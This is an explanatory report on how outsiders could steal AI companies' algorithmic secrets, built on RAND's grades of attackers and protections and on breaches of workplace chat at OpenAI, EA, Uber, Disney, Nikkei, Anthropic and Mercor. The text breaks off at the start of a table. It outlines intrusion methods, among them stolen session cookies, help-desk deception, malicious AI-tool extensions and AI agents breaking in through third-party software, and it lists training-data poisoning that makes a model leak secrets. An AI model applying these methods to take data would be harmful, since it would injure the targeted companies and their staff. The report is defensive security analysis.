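# How outsiders could steal AI companies' algorithmic secrets: workplace chat, computer intrusion and office access

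## What are algorithmic secrets, and who counts as an outsider?

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, such as a cheaper way to train a model or a way to get better answers from a finished one. Leading AI companies use three main inputs (computing power, data and algorithms), and some of the algorithms are simple enough for a thief to write down in a notebook. Much of the thinking on how to protect them comes from RAND, an American research organisation, whose *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them "algorithmic insights". The term "algorithmic secrets" appears in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI development might unfold.

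RAND's definition covers both an idea itself and the code that implements it. It excludes model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which companies store as very large files. It also excludes raw datasets and anything the whole field already knows, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own implementation.

### Three kinds of secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort secrets by the stage at which each technique applies. Their examples have all been published and are no longer secret, but they show what such secrets look like.

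Training secrets improve a model before or during its main training run. The "Chinchilla" result of 2022, for example, can be summarized in one sentence: with a fixed computing budget, a developer can often get a better model by training a smaller one on more data.

Post-training secrets are methods for changing a model after that run, usually at low cost. InstructGPT, also from 2022, combined three steps: training the model further on examples of good answers, training a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and using trial and error to push the first model towards answers the second one scores highly. This family of methods is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

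Inference secrets make a finished model faster or cheaper to run, or more capable. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next stretch of text and the large model checks the draft, which takes less time than having the large model write every word.

The stages overlap. RAND's catalogue, for example, lists chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps, under both post-training and inference. The form a secret takes matters much more to a thief than the stage it belongs to.

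### What makes a secret easy to take

According to RAND, six properties of a secret matter here. Four affect how someone could steal it: its size, how many people need it, where it resides, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. The other two, how well it transfers and how long it stays valuable, affect whether anyone would want to steal it.

Algorithmic secrets vary widely in size. One person can memorise a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain, but a thief who wants a whole custom training pipeline, with tens of thousands of lines of code, has to copy files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between a secret's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. For example, participants in their workshop thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

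A secret is also harder to protect when more people need it to do their jobs. A small research team can keep some techniques to itself, but many are of no use until engineers and operations staff apply them, and each extra person adds a laptop, an account and a memory that could expose the secret. Dean guessed in April 2025 that around 1,000 employees at a leading US company had fairly broad access to such know-how, and expected about 2,000 to have a meaningful share of it through 2026.

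With numbers of that order, trust is a weak protection. Sella Nevo, a co-author of the RAND report, gave an example about weights in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose that 50 people have access and that each is 98 per cent certain not to leak. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. With 1,000 people, each would have to be 99.9 per cent reliable to give roughly the same odds. Nevo was talking about willing thieves, but the same calculation applies to accounts that an outsider might hijack, since one is enough. It assumes that the risks are independent, though they may well be correlated among colleagues who share the same software and training.

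The methods that can work for stealing a secret depend on where it is kept. A training recipe may exist as code in a repository, a design document, slides for management and knowledge in the heads of the people who wrote it. A thief can go after the code, the document or a conversation, and needs only one of them, so RAND does not try to match particular protections to particular kinds of secret.

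Outsiders can learn some algorithmic secrets by observing a model. Anyone who used an early reasoning model could see that the company had trained it to work through problems at length, and a patient observer can partly infer a model's architecture from its benchmark results, outputs and response times. But a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Break-ins make the most sense for hidden secrets like this, because rivals can study the others without breaking in.

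Transferability is how easily a technique carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. Someone who stole reinforcement learning from human feedback before it was published would not have gained a usable model, but with the necessary chips and engineers, they could have used the technique to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

A secret's shelf life depends on how soon something better replaces the technique and how soon another company finds it independently. Some secrets stay valuable for weeks and others for years. A year-long operation is wasted on a technique that rivals will rediscover next month, unless the intruder gains lasting access and can read each new technique as it appears. RAND's judgements on transferability and shelf life are qualitative, and it gives no figures for how either is distributed among real secrets.

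### Why protections for weights do less for secrets

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. A five-page training recipe, at about 3,000 characters a page and one byte per character, takes up 15 kilobytes, which is some 130 million times smaller. Dean similarly compares 2 terabytes of weights with 1 kilobyte of important secrets a month and puts the gap at "around a million times", but the two figures differ by a factor of two billion.

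One defence relies on the large size of model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described limits on the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Someone copying the weights must either move an unusual amount of data, which security systems can detect and block, or copy slowly and risk discovery for longer. The same limit would not protect a recipe. A cap that stretched the theft of 2 terabytes over a full year would still allow about 63 kilobytes a second, enough to send the 15-kilobyte recipe in a quarter of a second. No practical cap could prevent this, because one that blocked 15 kilobytes would also block email.

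Anthropic called these limits preliminary at the time and said its more than 100 targeted security controls focused on protecting weights. Some of those controls should also hinder someone trying to steal secrets. For instance, restricting which programs can run on staff computers makes any intrusion harder.

A second defence is to keep the asset only on servers. RAND's earlier report on weights, from 2024, bans them from laptops and other local devices from the second of its five security levels upward. This rule removes whole categories of attack, and staff can still use a model by sending it requests. Researchers cannot use a training method that way. They have to read it, discuss it and write code for it, which leaves copies in chat logs, email attachments, notebooks, drafts of conference talks and abandoned branches of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard complete isolation of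 secrets as extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. Central storage still helps with large pipelines and reduces the number of stray copies.

Protecting algorithmic secrets also requires protecting weights, because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques used to make it. RAND therefore treats security for weights as the base and adds measures for secrets.

### Where the insider ends and the outsider begins

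In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider broadly, as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors, cleaners and repair staff. An employee who means no harm but clicks on a link in a fraudulent email, or lets a stranger follow them through a secure door, counts as an unintentional insider threat.

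The rest of this report uses a narrower definition, which is more useful for assessing what a company has to fear from people it never hired. An outsider route is a way to obtain secrets without any employee knowingly helping. This excludes engineers who copy files for a rival, researchers who take bribes, applicants whom a foreign intelligence service trained for the job, and former employees who knowingly pass on what they learned.

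People who exploit an employee's mistake still count as outsiders. The employee may have been deceived, as when someone gives a login code to a caller posing as technical support, or may only have been careless. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* describes an exposure that involved no deceit. In late March 2026, security researchers found an unsecured data store linked to the system that Anthropic used to manage its web content. Nearly 3,000 unpublished items, including a draft blog post, were open to anyone who had the addresses. Some outsiders do not need an employee to make a mistake, such as an attacker who uses a zero-day (a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about) or one who photographs a whiteboard through a window.

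In practice, the distinction between insiders and outsiders is not always clear. An intruder who copies an employee's session token, the piece of data that keeps a user logged in, can act as that employee, and the company's logs will show the employee's name. An investigator may at first be unable to tell whether the employee or someone else committed the theft. Security Magazine lists "compromised insiders", people whose accounts or devices an attacker has taken over, alongside malicious and negligent ones. It also counts AI agents as insiders when they act with permissions a company has given them.

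Cleaners are hard to classify. Dean suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important secrets. CISA counts the cleaner as an insider, whereas Dean treats theft by "other people with physical access to offices" as something that needs no insider. The cleaner is allowed in the building but not allowed to see the research, and can take roughly what any other visitor left alone there could take. It therefore makes sense to group the case with office access, even though a bribed cleaner knowingly helps with the theft.

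Conversation is also hard to classify. Intelligence officers use the term "elicitation" for steering a friendly technical chat so that a researcher reveals more than they realise. This counts as an outsider route because the researcher has not agreed to help, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group it with bribery and extortion as human intelligence. They also point out that real campaigns usually combine several methods. A campaign that depends on a willing employee falls outside the definition, however much hacking follows.

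Official guidance on insider threats also covers outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, adding material on remote work, the use of AI to deceive people and visitor screening. Much of the new material concerns how strangers gain access.

### Five grades of attacker and five of protection

Outsiders differ as much in resources as in methods, from a hobbyist working over a weekend to a state intelligence service. RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, a scale it carried over from its work on model weights. It uses staffing figures as benchmarks, so an OC4 operation is one about as capable as 100 specialists working for a year, whoever carries it out. Each OC level has a matching insight security level, from ISL1 to ISL5, which is a set of protections meant to stop attackers at that level.

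| Level | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget for the operation | What the matching ISL adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Basic security, such as multi-step login, encryption and monitoring of key devices |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; managed devices; staff training |
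| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Formal compartments, each open only to named people; software that blocks leaks; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment; soundproofed rooms; travel rules |
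| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Isolated, hardened buildings; no remote work on secrets; no one in two top compartments |

Budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Attackers from OC3 upwards also start with substantial infrastructure, and those at OC4 and OC5 have legal cover and can intercept communications.

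OC3 covers both outsiders and insiders. It includes criminal groups of ten professionals, but also a single disgruntled researcher who has little money or hacking skill but can already open the files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group them because robust defence against either takes a similar level of investment, though the measures overlap only in part. A company that has kept every criminal gang out of its network has therefore demonstrated only part of what ISL3 requires.

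The protection levels are cumulative, and the higher ones offer less certainty. A system at ISL1 can "likely" stop amateurs, while one at ISL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. RAND set these benchmarks partly from expert ratings, and a company reaches a level by putting the right measures in place. Dean built a parallel scale that uses the same attackers but tests how much they can get. To reach a given level, a company must have a 95 per cent chance of keeping an attacker of that grade from getting more than 1 of the 10 most important kilobytes of the past month. A kilobyte is about 170 words of English, or one long chat message.

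## Which routes can which attackers use?

RAND's 2026 study is the main public attempt to match attackers to methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 routes to an algorithmic secret and asked experts which ones each grade of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, could use. The answers are informed opinion, and RAND has not published the individual ratings.

### How RAND produced its ratings

The researchers held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten asynchronously by filling in worksheets. They rated how feasible each route was and how well protections worked. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, searched the literature for documented cases and collected comments on a draft. They then compared the perceived strength of attackers and protections to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

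Twenty people is a small panel for 220 combinations of 44 routes and five grades of attacker. RAND lists eight participants under security engineering or security leadership, three under human intelligence attacks and only one under AI research, so the panel was probably better equipped to judge whether someone could get in than how much a rival could do with what the intruder found.

It is also unclear what the experts were rating. In one chapter, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. In the next chapter, they write that experts rated each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). If the answers were yes or no, the score reflects how many experts said yes, not how feasible they thought the route was. A route that everyone considered barely possible would get a 5, and one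 that half considered easy and half considered impossible would score in the middle.

The scores might have settled this, but the report doesn't include them. It refers readers to Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix deals only with dividing information into compartments. The web page where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the report doesn't list a separate file of scores either. Only a handful of general findings, with examples, are public, and they don't show how far the experts disagreed about any one route.

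RAND (2024), the earlier study of model weights, did publish a table of scores and define them. Each score estimated the chance that a single operation by the most capable attacker in a grade would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained. The 2026 study adapted this method. If it kept the same definition, a route that is "feasible" for an amateur gets the amateur part of the way, against a company that may be less well defended than a leading AI developer.

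Neither study measured how often attacks happen. RAND relied on expert opinion because most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Counting detected attacks would therefore underestimate the most capable attackers. That is a fair argument, but the same secrecy leaves little public data to correct the experts where they are wrong. The 2026 ratings date from May 2025, before the AI agents that may since have changed what an amateur can do.

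### The 44 routes

The catalogue has nine categories, the same as in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 routes carried over from the study of weights and six new ones. The new routes are elicitation, former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. Most of these work because a person can see, hear or remember a secret, which isn't possible with a trillion weights.

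| Category | Routes in 2024 | Routes in 2026 | Examples | Does a route need someone inside who knowingly helps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Known flaws left unfixed; zero-days | No |
| Taking over existing logins | 4 | 3 | Deceiving staff; using exposed passwords | No |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | 2 | Flaws in encryption or login systems | No |
| Bypassing access controls | 3 | 2 | Wrong settings; poorly protected extra copies | No |
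| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 5 | Coding assistants that reveal restricted code | No |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Bribery; planted job candidates; elicitation | Three always, three sometimes, elicitation never |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Hidden microphones; attacks on wireless equipment | No |
| Physical access to systems | 7 | 9 | Stolen laptops; looking over a shoulder | One sometimes |
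| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Corrupted software packages; suppliers' systems | No |

The figure of 38 inherited routes is hard to reproduce because, although both lists have 38 such entries, only about 30 match by name. Eight routes from 2024 are missing from the newer list, including password guessing and hidden backdoors in security products. Eight entries that RAND treats as inherited are not named in the older list, including seduction, leaks through coding assistants and the use of front companies. Some of these differences come from merging and renaming. Still, the four categories of conventional hacking shrank from 15 routes to 10 between the two lists, while unusual access to data or networks grew from three to nine.

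RAND's descriptions allow a rough division of the routes by whether they need an insider who knowingly helps, though RAND did not sort them this way. Bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate always need one. Four others can work with or without one. A former employee may sell a technique or mention it without realising that it was secret, and someone in a relationship with a spy may or may not know that their partner is one. An investor can force or trick a company into granting access, and the person who carries a hard drive out of the building may be an employee or a thief. The other 37 routes do not need a knowing insider.

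That count doesn't measure how much theft occurs by each route. It includes military takeover of a building, which is much less likely than a stolen password, and one bribed researcher may reveal more information than a dozen of the technical routes combined.

### What an amateur can do

Experts judged several routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, who are lone amateurs with up to $1,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering, compromised software and former employees as examples. The first four require no willing insider and depend heavily on a mistake by the defender.

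Programmers often accidentally leave credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open a system, in their code, and anyone who finds them can use them to log in. According to a figure that RAND cites, 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, contain an unprotected credential. At that rate, a research group that saved 1,000 changes a week would make five or six such changes a week unless it screened for them.

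A misconfigured system, such as a database open to the whole internet, has settings that let in people it should keep out. More than 11 per cent of reported data breaches in the United States involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself. AI developers are especially prone to this because they use many cloud services and data stores, each of which someone has to set up correctly.

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving access. It costs little, and slightly more advanced versions get past the most common kinds of multi-step login. AI researchers are used to sharing ideas, so a technical question from a stranger does not seem odd to them. Those who work from home also cannot check in person whether a colleague really sent a strange message.

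Attackers can use compromised software without contacting the victim. AI companies build on large numbers of free, open-source packages, and an attacker who corrupts one can reach everyone who installs it. In December 2022, hackers replaced a package used by test versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, with a malicious one. They extracted sensitive data from the machines of people who had installed the update without checking it. Experts thought that tampering with hardware was much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who seldom have access to factories or shipments.

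An amateur can use these routes because the company has left them unprotected. Anyone can read an unencrypted file, for example, without the rare skill needed to break good encryption. For the same reason, cheap, ordinary measures, most of them in the two lowest security levels, do a lot to close these routes.

Amateurs have to use whatever access they can find. A stolen login may belong to a salesperson who has never seen a training recipe. Repeated attempts partly make up for this. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of reaching something valuable, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed, and leading AI companies can expect far more than 100.

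### What more money buys

Some routes depend on the attacker's resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each. An amateur at OC1 cannot afford any of them, and an attacker at OC2 would have to spend the whole budget on the cheapest. A criminal syndicate at OC3, with up to $1 million, could buy many of them but not the most expensive. A purchased zero-day can also stay usable for years. An earlier RAND study found that an average of 6.9 years passed between a developer discovering a zero-day and someone else publicly disclosing it.

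Price is a poor guide to who can use other routes. An amateur can afford a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but getting it onto a researcher's desk is harder. For states, prices overstate how hard an attack is. As RAND pointed out in 2024, states build tools and infrastructure once and use them many times, so each further attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

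In its study of model weights, RAND gave eight of the 38 routes the lowest feasibility score for every attacker up to OC3, but rated them feasible at OC4 or OC5. At most 30 routes are therefore open to attackers at OC3 or below. The number open to outside criminals may be smaller, because OC3 includes insiders. RAND gives no such count for algorithmic secrets.

RAND set its protection levels partly by estimating which attackers could manage each route, so the levels are indirect evidence of those estimates. Measures to stop people watching through windows first appear at ISL3, and soundproof rooms at ISL4. This suggests the researchers thought a well-funded criminal group might watch a whiteboard from outside, but that serious eavesdropping on conversations was more likely to come from states. The levels are only a loose guide, because the researchers also weighed costs and the value of overlapping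 defences, and experts disagreed about whether some of the physical measures were worthwhile.

The ratings for weaker attackers are probably more reliable than those for states, because in 2024 experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about conventional hacking than about physical access, supply chains or human intelligence. The finding that amateurs can exploit exposed passwords and wrong settings is therefore fairly reliable. The rating of software supply chains is less certain, and RAND lists only one of its 20 participants in that field.

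### Human intelligence and elicitation

Participants in the 2026 workshop consistently ranked human intelligence, or spying through people, as the top threat to algorithmic secrets. A company could fix every careless setting and replace every leaked password, and still lose a secret because an employee revealed it over dinner.

RAND published no separate ratings for bribery, extortion and planted candidates, so it is hard to tell how much of this concern was about outsiders. But in explaining the result, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasize employees who accidentally reveal information in casual conversations, conference talks and social settings.

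Attackers can cause such accidents deliberately by steering a friendly chat towards a secret, which is called elicitation. They don't break into anything or ask for a document, and the employee may think it was just a pleasant chat.

Minot Air Force Base's *The art of elicitation*, written for staff at an American bomber base, gives an example of how easily a stranger can draw out information. The stranger makes small talk with a maintenance supervisor and passes on a compliment about the supervisor's work. By the time the stranger asks how many B-52 bombers the base has, the supervisor has already revealed what the crew does, that it has ten people and that it works 12-hour days, six days a week. Each fact seems harmless, but together they indicate how busy the base is and that its workload has risen.

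Outsiders may find it easier to get information from AI researchers than from air force staff. The field rewards open discussion, and researchers do not always know which details are secret and which are publishable. Poster sessions and conference dinners give strangers a natural reason to ask technical questions. Even a partial answer can be useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recorded, when coding their workshop notes, that an algorithmic secret can fit into a 30-minute call and that knowing what does not work is also valuable. A researcher who mentions that their team has given up on a popular method may save a rival months of experiments.

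The conversation can also take place online. In a bulletin, threat analysts at the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) describe adversaries who build trust through in-game chats and private channels and gradually draw out details of a person's work. DCSA (2025) also warns that people who are leaving a job are especially easy targets for someone posing as an employer. A researcher leaving an AI company, for example, might describe their recent work in an interview for a job that does not exist.

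The evidence for elicitation at AI companies is thin. RAND's catalogue gives real cases or experiments for the other five new routes but none for this one. This is partly because a conversation leaves no log and the victim does not know there is anything to report. The experts' emphasis on human intelligence is also new, as experts' views on it varied widely in the 2024 study. The change may have come from the subject, since people can reveal techniques in conversation but not weights, or from the choice of participants, three of whom specialised in human intelligence attacks.

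Better records would help decide between these explanations. American companies cleared for classified work must report suspicious contacts to the government, and DCSA's *Elicitation* (2021) lists elicitation among them. An AI company without such a clearance doesn't have to, so when a researcher there does notice a stranger asking too many questions, the incident may never reach anyone who could compare it with others.

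## How do intruders get into workplace chat, and what do they find?

Staff at AI companies also discuss their work on chat services such as Slack, which keep a record of the conversation. An intruder who gets into the chat can read what researchers tell each other without meeting any of them. This has happened at least once at a leading AI company.

### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its AI technologies. The New York Times made the theft public in July 2024, citing two anonymous people who knew about it. According to the article, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, the details came from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds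 its AI. The article doesn't report how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or how many messages the hacker copied.

The hacker never reached those systems, but that is more reassuring for model weights than for algorithmic secrets, which can fit in a chat message. Nobody outside the company knows whether this hacker found any such secrets. "Details about the design" could mean a new training method or something a rival would have guessed anyway.

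OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports*. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't inform the FBI or other law enforcement. They thought the hacker was a private person without known links to any foreign state, so they didn't see the theft as a threat to national security.

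Even if they were right about the hacker, that was limited reassurance, because a private individual can sell or publish stolen material. A better reason for calm was how little harm the material could do. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. But she was talking about the models of that time, and a technique that poses no danger to the public can still save a competitor a lot of money.

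Some OpenAI employees worried that China or another foreign adversary could steal the company's technology in the same way. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on the safety of future AI, argued in a memo to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024.

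Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was dismissed. Aschenbrenner said the company's stated reason was a leak of other information, and argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report by The Information that the alleged leak was to journalists. These accounts don't establish whether the memo's warning was correct. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said the company had begun investing in security years before it released ChatGPT.

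### Why chat is worth breaking into

Companies often keep years of old messages, and chat services make them easy to search. Someone who takes over an account can usually read everything its owner could, including discussions from before the owner joined the company. For a thief looking for algorithmic secrets, these messages may be more useful than the code itself. A training program can have thousands of settings, and the code alone doesn't show which of them matter. In chat, researchers tell each other which change helped, by how much, and what they tried first. They also complain about failed experiments, which seldom make it into finished code.

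Many channels are also open to far more people than need them. In 2024 an intruder used one Disney employee's account to download about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of Slack channels (more than 10,000, according to TechRadar's *Hacker pleads guilty to illegally accessing Disney Slack channels*).

A company's outside partners often use the same chat system as its staff. In 2025, hackers got into the Slack system of Nikkei, the Japanese media group that owns the Financial Times, and may have exposed the names, email addresses and chat histories of 17,368 people. Nikkei employs more than 3,000 people, according to Antoniuk's *Japanese media giant Nikkei reports Slack breach exposing employee and partner records*. Those affected included business partners as well as staff, and each had a login that someone could steal. One infected device was enough to let the hackers in, according to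 Freedom of the Press Foundation's *A single infected device exposes media giant's Slack chats*.

Staff also paste things into chat that should be kept elsewhere. TechRadar reports that the Disney material included source code and credentials. An intruder who could at first only read chat may soon be able to use such credentials to get into other systems.

Intruders can also take attachments. If the Disney intruder took 1.1 terabytes from 10,000 channels, the average was 110 megabytes per channel, enough for roughly 18 million words of plain text. People don't type that much, so most of the data was probably images and other files. At an AI company, the equivalent would be slides, graphs of results and design documents.

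Finally, people trust messages from colleagues. Most office workers have learned to be suspicious of odd emails from outside, but a direct message in the company's chat arrives under a familiar name, often with a photograph and earlier conversations. An intruder can use that trust to get into systems that the stolen account can't open.

### Copied session tokens and deceived help desks

The 2021 theft from the video game publisher Electronic Arts (EA) shows how intruders can get into workplace chat. A copied session token lets an intruder bypass both the password and any second check, such as a code on a phone, because the chat service issues the token only after the user has passed them. Browsers often store session tokens in small files called cookies, and criminals buy and sell stolen cookies.

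A representative of the EA hackers told Vice that the group had bought stolen cookies for $10 and used them to get into the company's Slack. That price is 1 per cent of the budget RAND allows an attacker in OC1, RAND's lowest grade. The hackers then contacted IT support, posing as an employee who had lost a phone at a party, and asked for a login code for the corporate network. The representative said this worked twice.

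Every company needs a way to let employees back in when they lose a phone, and the staff who do this can bypass its login checks. EA's support staff apparently accepted a message from a colleague's Slack account as enough proof of identity.

The hackers used chat only to get into EA's corporate network. From there they reached its development systems, which held the most valuable material. They took source code for the football game FIFA 21 and for Frostbite, the engine behind games such as Battlefield. They also showed Vice internal documents that they said came from the theft, some about the use of AI in games.

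The hackers gave Vice screenshots of the Slack conversation, and EA confirmed the outline of their story. How much they took is less certain, because they claimed 780 gigabytes but EA mentioned only "a limited amount of game source code and related tools" in a statement quoted in *EA just suffered a major hack* (Vanian, 2021). The hackers offered the material for sale on underground forums. EA said that they had not accessed any player data, that it expected no effect on its business, and that it was working with law enforcement.

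### Malware on employees' own computers

Companies can control what runs on the laptops they issue, but they have much less control over employees' home computers. Many employees use those computers for work or store work passwords on them. Malicious software on a home computer can collect the passwords, and the company's security team may see nothing unusual until an intruder uses them.

In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber's systems through a contractor's account. In its *Security update* (2022), Uber said the attacker had probably bought the contractor's corporate password on the dark web, after malware on the contractor's personal device had exposed it. Uber also required the contractor to approve each login, but the attacker kept trying until the contractor accepted a request. This check works only if people refuse requests for logins they didn't start, and someone who gets many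 in a row may give in or assume there is a fault.

The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and through them gained higher permissions in tools including Slack. Uber found that the attacker had downloaded some internal Slack messages and information from its finance team's invoicing tool. It found no sign of access to the systems that run its apps or to the databases that hold sensitive user data. Uber published these findings within days, while the investigation was still under way, so they may be incomplete.

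The Disney case began in early 2024, when Ryan Mitchell Kramer posted a program online that was supposed to make AI-generated art but also gave him access to the computers of people who installed it. 404 Media, a technology news site, describes it as an extension for ComfyUI, a popular interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion. A Disney employee downloaded it to a personal computer, which let Kramer into an online account where the employee kept passwords for home and work, including the login for Disney's Slack.

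Kramer downloaded the Slack data in May 2024 but did not contact the employee until July, when he posed as a Russian activist group and threatened to release the data. The employee didn't respond, and on 12 July Kramer published Disney's Slack files and the employee's bank and medical information. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer*, he agreed to plead guilty to two felonies, each carrying up to five years in prison. He also admitted that at least two other people had downloaded the malicious file and that he had got into their accounts.

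This type of bait could work well on AI researchers, who probably try new AI tools more often than most people. Disney replaced Slack with Microsoft Teams after the breach, but Kramer had used a valid login, and Teams logins can be stolen too.

The Nikkei intruders also got in by infecting an employee's computer and stealing the Slack login. Computer Weekly reports that the computer was the employee's personal machine. Nikkei discovered the breach in September 2025. It said it had no evidence that information about journalists' sources or reporting had leaked, and it did not comment on who was responsible. The intruders could have seen the data of 17,368 people, but it is unclear how much they copied.

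### Connected software and the chat provider

An intruder may not need an employee's login if they can break into an app connected to the company's chat. Companies connect calendars, meeting recorders and, increasingly, AI assistants. Each app has its own permission to read or post messages, which it uses without a person logging in each time. An app that only needs to post reminders in one channel may have permission to read hundreds, and anyone who breaks into it can read everything the app can.

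The closest known case at an AI company may not have involved an over-privileged app. In October 2026, Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in third-party business software. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that the agents reached Slack messages, meeting transcripts, and details of salaries and job offers in less than 12 hours. The published accounts don't explain how that software gave the agents access to Slack messages. The software may have had permission to read Slack, or it may have stored copies of messages.

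Anthropic gave a milder account, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). It confirmed that the researchers had got into a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contact information for customers and partners. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. Cathedral sells security and benefits from a dramatic story, while Anthropic has good reason to play the breach down. Neither company mentioned research secrets, and their accounts are compatible because sales and personnel staff also use Slack.

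Anthropic also said that Cathedral had tried for several days to break into its software directly and failed before turning to the business software. If so, an attacker that couldn't get past the company's own defences got in through a supplier's product in less than half a day. This is a single case, but it suggests that an AI company's chat may be only as safe as the weakest software with access to it.

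Intruders may also get chat data from AI companies' suppliers. Mercor, which provides training data to AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a security breach in the spring of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The breach was a supply chain attack through LiteLLM, an open-source library that links applications to AI services. Data that appeared on a leak site allegedly included Slack information and internal support tickets (Alger, 2026, *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*). The attackers claimed to have about 4 terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026).

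It isn't clear whether any of this revealed an AI company's methods. It plausibly could, because people who produce training data have to discuss what the customer wants, and a detailed order shows what the customer is trying to teach its models. Part of a training recipe may therefore be discussed in a data supplier's Slack, even if the AI company secures its own.

The most ambitious target is the chat provider, which holds the messages of many companies. An intruder with enough access to its systems could read them without stealing any customer's login. This would probably take far more skill than buying a stolen login cookie, but it would suit a state that wants information from many organisations.

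The nearest example involves Microsoft, which makes Teams. The Star reports that in June 2024 the company's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used Microsoft's systems to launch a wide-ranging attack on US government networks. The attack is evidence that intruders can reach customers through a major provider, but it is not a documented theft of chat messages.

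### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Many of these intruders wanted attention. In September 2022 one of them, a British teenager named Arion Kurtaj, got into the Slack of Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, and posted a message threatening to release source code unless the company contacted him within 24 hours. He also stole 90 clips of an unreleased game. He was on bail for other hacks and under police protection in a hotel. Police had taken his laptop, so he used a TV streaming stick, the hotel television and a phone, according to AOL's *British teenager behind GTA 6 hack receives indefinite hospital order*. Public accounts, including Communications of the ACM's *Autistic Teen/Elite Cybercriminal Sentenced to Life in a Secure Hospital*, focus on this equipment and the blackmail, and leave unclear how he got into Slack.

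| Company | Way in | What the intruder took | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
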